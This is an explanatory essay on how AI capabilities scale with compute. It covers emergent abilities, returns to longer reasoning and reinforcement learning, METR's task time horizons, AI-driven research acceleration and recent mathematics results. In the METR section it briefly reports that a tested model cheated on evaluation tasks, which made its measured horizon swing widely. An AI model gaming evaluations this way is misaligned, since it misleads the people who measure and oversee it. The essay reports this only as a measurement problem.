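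### Emergent abilities

Some scores seemed to jump as models got larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

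In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers couldn't get it to score above chance, and suggested that the model's design might be at fault. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the compute, did score above chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps usually came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give no credit for a partly right answer. Suppose a model is doing a sum with a five-digit answer, it gets each digit right with the same probability, and each increase in compute halves its loss per digit.

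| Loss per digit | Chance of getting a digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, since it gets only about one sum in 3,000 right.

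Schaeffer's team tested this on GPT-3 models. When they scored answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

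A later test of reasoning in Korean fits this explanation. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models and found that scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, then rose suddenly. But a straight line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' scores on every step except the final answer.

### Which jumps survive

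In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that Schaeffer's team went too far. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Counting correct digits shows that the model is improving, but someone who needs the right total gets no benefit until every digit is correct.

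Berti and colleagues also object that the BIG-Bench analysis defined a jump too strictly. The range between the best and worst scores had to be more than 100 times the typical step between models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and scored them on the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance on MMLU stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level, which was about the same for all three sizes, and then climbed. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that a model's ability to memorise them changed abruptly with its size, even when they measured memorisation by loss.

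Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, revised in 2026, offer an explanation in which both views are partly right. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but the results depend partly on chance because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Zhao's team trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add the longer numbers and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden leap if a failure happened to precede a success, or a smooth rise if all the models came from the same group.

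The two groups remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule hadn't created them. The team also found a true threshold at three layers. No model with fewer layers could handle the longer numbers, but some with three could. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. The evidence comes from tiny models and from larger ones that the team partly reset and retrained, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times.

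Sun and Wang (2025) looked for jumps in public scores from thousands of models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no jumps on any of twelve benchmarks, only gradual and sometimes uneven changes. But averaging over many models with different designs would smooth out a jump even if every model had made it.

These results support thresholds for particular skills more than a single threshold for intelligence. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list appeared at very different scales, from about 10²⁰ operations for adding long numbers with written working to 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Word in Context. If a model learns thousands of skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its overall performance can still rise smoothly. Some researchers think this is why the loss curves are smooth.

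On the threshold reading of the chimpanzee comparison, many abilities arrive together, or one ability brings many others with it. The jump in MMLU scores looked like the best candidate for such a threshold because it covered 57 subjects. But Zhao and colleagues attribute it largely to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which would raise scores in all the subjects without adding knowledge. The experiments don't rule out a more general threshold at a larger scale, and a smooth loss curve wouldn't give much warning of one.

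### Thinking longer and trying again

Compute can also improve a model's answers after training. The model can reason longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best.

Repeated attempts are the easier case to analyse. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is never more than k times p, and doubling the attempts at most doubles it. But the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. When p is 1%, every 69 extra attempts halve it. On a single problem, extra compute can therefore increase reliability exponentially, if reliability is measured by the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

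The exponential return depends on three conditions that often aren't met. The model must have some chance of solving the problem, its attempts must not keep repeating the same mistake, and something must recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, but not whether a business plan is good. When answers can't be checked, developers often take the most common one, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

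Across a whole test, the score usually seems to rise with the logarithm of the number of attempts per problem. Suppose a test has 100 problems that a model solves within 10 attempts each, another 100 that take 10 to 100 attempts each, and so on up to a million attempts, for 600 problems in all. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves about 100 more problems. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use a more general model of reasoning to derive a similar pattern, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute.

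OpenAI published charts of this kind with o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Toby Ord pointed out in early 2025 that their horizontal axes were logarithmic, so the straight lines meant that steady gains required exponentially more compute. He called this characteristic of brute force. When OpenAI's o3 attempted a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, for example, using 172 times as much compute raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Unlike training, which developers pay for once, the extra thinking adds to the expense of every answer.

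Falling prices offset some of this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs 172 times as much as another would drop to the other's current cost in under four years.

More computation can also be worth paying for despite poor returns when a single correct answer is valuable enough. The DeepMind report's list of expensive runs includes one in which OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the run took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent. We can't infer from one successful run how the chance of success depends on compute, but the run does show that logarithmic returns don't limit AI to small achievements.

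### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Later in 2025, Ord compared the returns from reinforcement learning and from longer thinking, again using OpenAI's charts for o1. On the AIME mathematics contest, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. On this evidence, it would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much thinking.

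Other researchers had estimated that a model must do about a thousand times more thinking to match the effect of a hundredfold increase in training compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord combined the figures and concluded that the amount of reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to have the same effect.

Ord attributes the poor returns to how little the model learns from each answer. When a model learns to predict text, every token provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that the information available per hour of training falls by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

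Reinforcement learning still produced large gains, partly because developers initially used so little compute for it that a tenfold increase barely raised total training compute. Once it uses as much compute as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The estimate is based on a few points from one company's charts, and the slopes could differ on other tasks.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance followed S-shaped curves, and the researchers could predict the results of a long run from its early stages. Some changes to the training method raised the level at which the curve flattened, while others only helped the model reach that level sooner.

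### When the test runs out

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, reports that ten times the training compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and concludes that scale alone won't lead to human-level AI. In Shukla's figures, the gain from a tenfold increase shrinks as training compute grows, from about 12 points for models trained with 10²⁵ operations to 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷.

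But MMLU-Pro scores can't exceed 100%, so they must level off however the underlying ability grows. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard, and that a model with one unit of compute has even odds of answering each correctly. The table shows the score for three ways the odds could grow with compute.

| Compute | Odds grow as √C | Odds grow as C | Odds double with each added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
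| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |

The score flattens soonest in the last column, where returns are exponential. So we can't tell from a flat score near the top of a test whether ability has stopped growing or has exceeded what the test can measure.

Shukla's curve flattens partly because he assumed an S-shape that levels off near 95%. He fixed its position with two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is about half as large. Llama's position on the curve is also doubtful, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about six times Shukla's figure.

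Even if we accept the curve, we can describe it less gloomily. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gain is about 3.6 times smaller than the one before, so the distance to the ceiling also shrinks 3.6-fold. This means each increase removes about 72% of the errors that scaling could still remove. Someone who relies on the answers may care more about that reduction in errors than about the gain of one or two points.

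### Outside the fitted range

Scaling laws summarize data, and nobody has derived them from a principle that guarantees they will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating each one as a local model, since different ranges can have different slopes. Hoffmann's team got different predictions when they fitted their smallest, middle and largest runs separately, and they had only two comparable models at the largest scale. The GPT-4 forecast shows that loss can be extrapolated over four orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show whether this will work over the next four, or what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

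Scaling experiments also keep the method fixed to isolate the effect of compute, so their results exclude gains from better methods. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher with the same compute because its developers had found a better way to use it.

Small experiments can mislead researchers about whether a method helps. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA models to reason step by step improved their answers to word problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but helped those with about 100 billion. Researchers who tried either method only on small models would have dropped it, though others soon made instruction training work in smaller models of a different design. If compute and methods increase each other's value, as Yudkowsky suggests they did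 in the evolution of the brain, a curve fitted to results from one method will understate what more compute can eventually do.

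## What AI progress in practice shows

Scaling experiments keep the training method fixed, but AI companies change their methods constantly. Their customers also care more about whether a model can finish a piece of work than about its loss. Many researchers therefore measure progress by the length of task an AI can complete. That length has grown exponentially for years, but the growth could be due to more compute, better methods or both.

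### From reliability to task length

Suppose again that one mistake ruins a task. If the task has n independent steps and an AI gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the 50% horizon, the longest task the AI has an even chance of completing:

n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
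|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an AI's score on a test of single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but the AI can then complete tasks about ten times longer. When errors are rare, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. They tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers, was told at each turn which words to look up, and had to keep a running total of their numbers. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But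 the steps weren't independent. Models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering helped a lot.

The formula relates task length to reliability, not to compute, so it does not by itself show that such gains are exponential in compute, although people often call them exponential. Suppose the error rate falls as a power of compute, k·C^(−a). The horizon is then about (0.69/k)·C^a, also a power law, with the same exponent. If a is 0.18, the exponent for excess loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute makes the horizon only 1.5 times longer. For task length to grow exponentially with training compute, errors would have to shrink exponentially with it, which the scaling experiments did not find.

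Spending compute on repeated attempts can do better, as it did on single problems, if something reliably checks each step. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can retry the steps it gets wrong. With one attempt per step, its horizon is 7 steps. A second attempt raises this to 69, and a third to 693. Each extra attempt multiplies the horizon by about ten, so the returns are exponential. They end when the model reaches a step it can't do. If it can never do one step in a thousand, its horizon never exceeds about 693 steps. Few kinds of work have a reliable check on every step, but formal proofs do, and some programming comes close.

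### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so the research nonprofit METR measures their length by timing programmers it hired to do them. Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, which took about eight hours. On this scale, GPT-2 could handle tasks that take a person two seconds, while GPT-5 could handle tasks that take about three hours, 5,400 times as long.

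As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each AI's results. The chance that it completes a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

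| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
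| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

In METR's results, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, it would be only about 3.1 times shorter, so some tasks must be much harder for an AI than others that take people just as long.

The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (interval 104 to 158 days). METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. The trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry estimates that correcting for uncertainty about how long tasks take people could reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

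The test is also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The results also depend on how METR treats cheating. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. As of October, it had no time horizon it trusted for the newer leading models, so we can't use this measure to tell whether progress has sped up since the spring.

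### How task length depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's mathematical argument implies that the time horizon is a power law in effective compute. If so, models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when we plot the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute. Different families of models should have the same slope, even if one family's methods are better.

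Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, and also tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, lines with a single shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so some sizes were closer than others to the best balance between model size and data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

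The slope was 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies task length by 2.8, and doubling task length takes about 4.6 times the compute. These returns are sublinear but better than we would predict from the scaling laws for loss if we treated excess loss as the error rate per step. Part of the reason may be that larger models are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, which matters a great deal in a long task but very little in predicting the next word.

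The lines also bent downwards slightly at the top. A curve that flattens with more compute fitted even better, accounting for 97% of the variation. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two model families as decisive evidence either way. Neither family consists of reasoning models, whose slope could differ.

The exponent relating task length to compute is much higher if we ignore better algorithms. From 2019 to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, while training compute grew about fourfold a year. If compute were the only cause, the exponent would be ln(3.3)/ln(4), or 0.86. But better algorithms also made each operation count for about three times as much each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, and the exponent falls to ln(3.3)/ln(12), or 0.48. The table repeats the calculation for the faster trend since 2023.

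| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | Exponent for training compute alone | Exponent for effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 129 days | 7.1 times | 1.4 | 0.79 |

In the first row, counting algorithms brings the exponent close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured with the algorithms held fixed. In the second row, counting algorithms removes the superlinear returns that training compute alone would suggest, even if algorithms improved no faster than before. They probably improved faster, because developers spent these years teaching models to reason. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the exponent in the second row would be about 0.6.

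Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues used their slope to calculate a rate of 3.5-fold a year from METR's trend. This agrees with earlier estimates, but their confidence interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

They also used the model to estimate the effect of slower growth in compute. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will follow the old trend until about 2028 and then slow down. In that case, an AI with an even chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the returns to compute are also falling, as the bend in the lines may indicate, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

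These forecasts assume that AI doesn't speed up AI research. By late 2026, that assumption looked doubtful.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI ability. In three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth, which Epoch built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Developers had introduced more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at about the same time, so Epoch can't say which of them caused the acceleration in the other three.

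When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, some observers suspected that its high scores came simply from an unusually large training run. If so, progress would soon return to its earlier pace. Outsiders couldn't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it uses.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, where it interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on training compute, benchmark scores and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages from METR quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At the earlier rate, that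 year's progress would have taken about two years. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup.

The uncertainty about the acceleration is wider than the interval. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's overall estimate was a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, but it said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

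If a point on the index has become easier to gain as scores have risen, some of the acceleration comes from how the index is scaled. METR also notes that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

We can roughly estimate how much inputs other than training compute must have contributed. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues at Epoch found for theirs, and that effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 28, compared with 3 before. At an acceleration of 1.4, that factor would be 8. These are industry averages applied to one company, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but they show why METR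 had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since it would require an unusual increase in something other than compute.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, though other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

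The evidence for the 80% figure is hard to judge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff in informal polls estimated the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

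Code output gives a more cautious estimate. Anthropic's contributors now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since programming is only part of the job. If researchers used to spend half their time programming, a standard economic model implies their total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

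Individual researchers can become much more productive while the company's research speeds up far less. In Ho and Whitfill's example with an elasticity of 1, labour supplies only a third of research effort, so effort rises with the cube root of labour. If each researcher becomes 2.8 times as productive, research goes 1.4 times as fast, and if each becomes 12 times as productive, it goes 2.3 times as fast. If AI supplied 80% of the extra progress METR measured, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is between those two speeds.

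Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It removed METR's estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, which we would need to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the first scaling-law paper, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster."

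If METR is right, training compute isn't the only cause of progress, and a formula based on it alone would not have accounted for most of the change. But the AI assistants run on compute too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI work for every day of human work. Compute may therefore matter as much as before, with more of its effect now coming through the research that AI assistants do. This feedback could speed up progress even if the returns to training compute stayed at 0.454 or fell.

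### Sudden results in mathematics

Mathematics looks like the best example of a jump. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website tracking the problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing problems from across mathematics, all found within weeks. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi) counts 90 of the 500 most important open problems among them.

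*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and people had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. On these problems, then, AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

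Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that the average solution in OpenAI's October results took about as much compute as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, far less than the Navier–Stokes result had taken a month earlier. The improvement came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train that model.

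A gradual improvement in ability can produce a sudden jump in results like this. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it in 37% of attempts. If a model's horizon doubles every 129 days, this tenfold reduction in errors per step takes about 14 months, and for most of that time the model will appear to make no progress on long proofs.

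The choice of problems makes the change look even more sudden. Famous problems stay open because they are slightly or far beyond what people have managed. While AI was weaker than the best mathematicians, it solved almost none of these problems, even as it steadily improved. Once it passed those mathematicians, it could suddenly solve a whole backlog. The pace may not last, because the remaining problems are ones AI has already failed to solve. OpenAI's agents attempted about 4,000 problems in October and solved about 9% of them.

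This burst could therefore reflect either smooth growth in ability whose effects appear only past a threshold, or a real jump in the unreleased model's ability. To tell which, we would need to know how earlier models did on the same 4,000 problems, including how close they came to solving the ones they failed.

### Slower gains in everyday research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

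The same company's AI could thus solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it failed more than half the time at ordinary work that takes an afternoon. The length of the tasks can't fully explain this difference. A famous theorem is stated precisely, so it's clear what would count as a solution, whereas a colleague's request for a change to a large software system usually leaves a lot unsaid.

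From March to October, the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of nearly 3. Suppose success on OpenAI's tasks falls with task length as it does on METR's. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the length of tasks the models could complete grew about 3-fold in those seven months. If it is a tenth, the length grew about 6-fold. METR's recent trend implies about 3.2-fold growth over the same period. On this assumption, AI performance on everyday research was improving at least about as fast as on the benchmarks, from a lower starting point.

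### Whether benchmark horizons overstate real work

Ramez Naam thinks time horizons measured on benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticises how engineers and businesspeople post METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

OpenAI's figures support him on the level of the horizon. METR judged in spring 2026 that the companies' best internal models probably had 50% horizons of at least 16 hours. Half a year later, OpenAI's agents still succeeded slightly less than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. Their horizon on that work was at least five times shorter than the benchmark suggested.

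METR's researchers have found similar gaps. Coding benchmarks usually count a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests. METR's *Notes* reports that when the researchers asked software maintainers to review agents' changes that had passed such tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback, which programmers normally get. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take a month require working with other people.

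Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Kwa, in another note for METR (2026), reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. In one set of paid programming jobs, a job's pay didn't predict whether a model could do it, though better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

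The main reply to Naam is that if benchmarks exaggerate horizons by a constant factor, this mainly delays progress on real work rather than changing its direction. If real horizons are ten times shorter than measured ones and both double every 129 days, real work lags the benchmark by about 14 months. If they are a hundred times shorter, it lags by about 28 months. Naam's objection would be much stronger if the gap were widening. The improvement on OpenAI's research tasks suggests that it isn't, although seven months at one company is a short record, and researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit the agents.

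Others argue that METR's horizons are too low. People also fail at long tasks, so we might instead look for the task length at which an AI becomes less likely to succeed than a person. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes this comparison and gets the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. The result is very sensitive to how well people do. If properly motivated experts would do about twice as well as METR's programmers on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes. The article concedes that METR needs better data on people, but notes that the stronger comparison only moves the estimated date for matching humans from early to late 2026.

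Revenue is a measure of real work that doesn't depend on a test. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the exponent linking revenue to compute rose from 0.8 to 1.1 and then to 1.5, so returns by this measure have recently been superlinear.

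But revenue can grow even if models don't improve, as more people discover what existing ones can do. Revenue also started from a small base, and if it kept growing 8-fold a year it would soon exceed what the world spends on skilled work. The growth is still evidence against the view that benchmark gains are an illusion, since customers found the models worth paying for.

### When information is scarce

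The statement of a mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, and a computer can check a formal proof. In programming, an AI can run its code to see whether it works. In other fields, solving a problem often requires a fact about the world that an AI can't learn by thinking longer.

Suppose a new drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50% to 55%. A trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If the benefit is half as large, the trial needs about four times as many. If recovery takes a year, the trial takes at least a year. A cleverer researcher may choose a better drug to test, but because chance affects how many patients recover, no researcher can work out from the first hundred patients how the rest would have responded.

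Prediction can run into a similar limit. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more precisely extends the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or less than a week. For this kind of problem, even better data brings only logarithmic returns, and more compute may bring none once the model makes full use of the data it has.

People who expect large effects from AI answer that researchers could make much better use of what they already have. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals in a mixture causes a reaction, and that a test can tell whether a group of chemicals contains it. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Testing half of them, then half of whichever group must contain it, and so on, takes at most 10. Better reasoning can therefore cut the number of tests about a hundredfold. But it can't guarantee an answer in fewer than 10, because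 nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Where scientists are still wasteful, more intelligence could bring rapid progress for a while and then very little, until somebody runs more experiments or invents a more informative one.

An AI could also run many experiments at once, which helps if they are short and cheap but not if each one depends on the result of the previous one. Ten one-year studies take one year if they run at the same time, but ten years if they have to run in sequence, however fast the researcher thinks between them.

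Experiments slow down AI research more than mathematics but less than medicine. They take time, and small ones can give misleading results about large models. But they run on computers, so a company can do more of them by adding hardware, and AI can help make each one cheaper. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of data, experiments or computing power would stop progress in the following 12 months. METR's staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in this conclusion.
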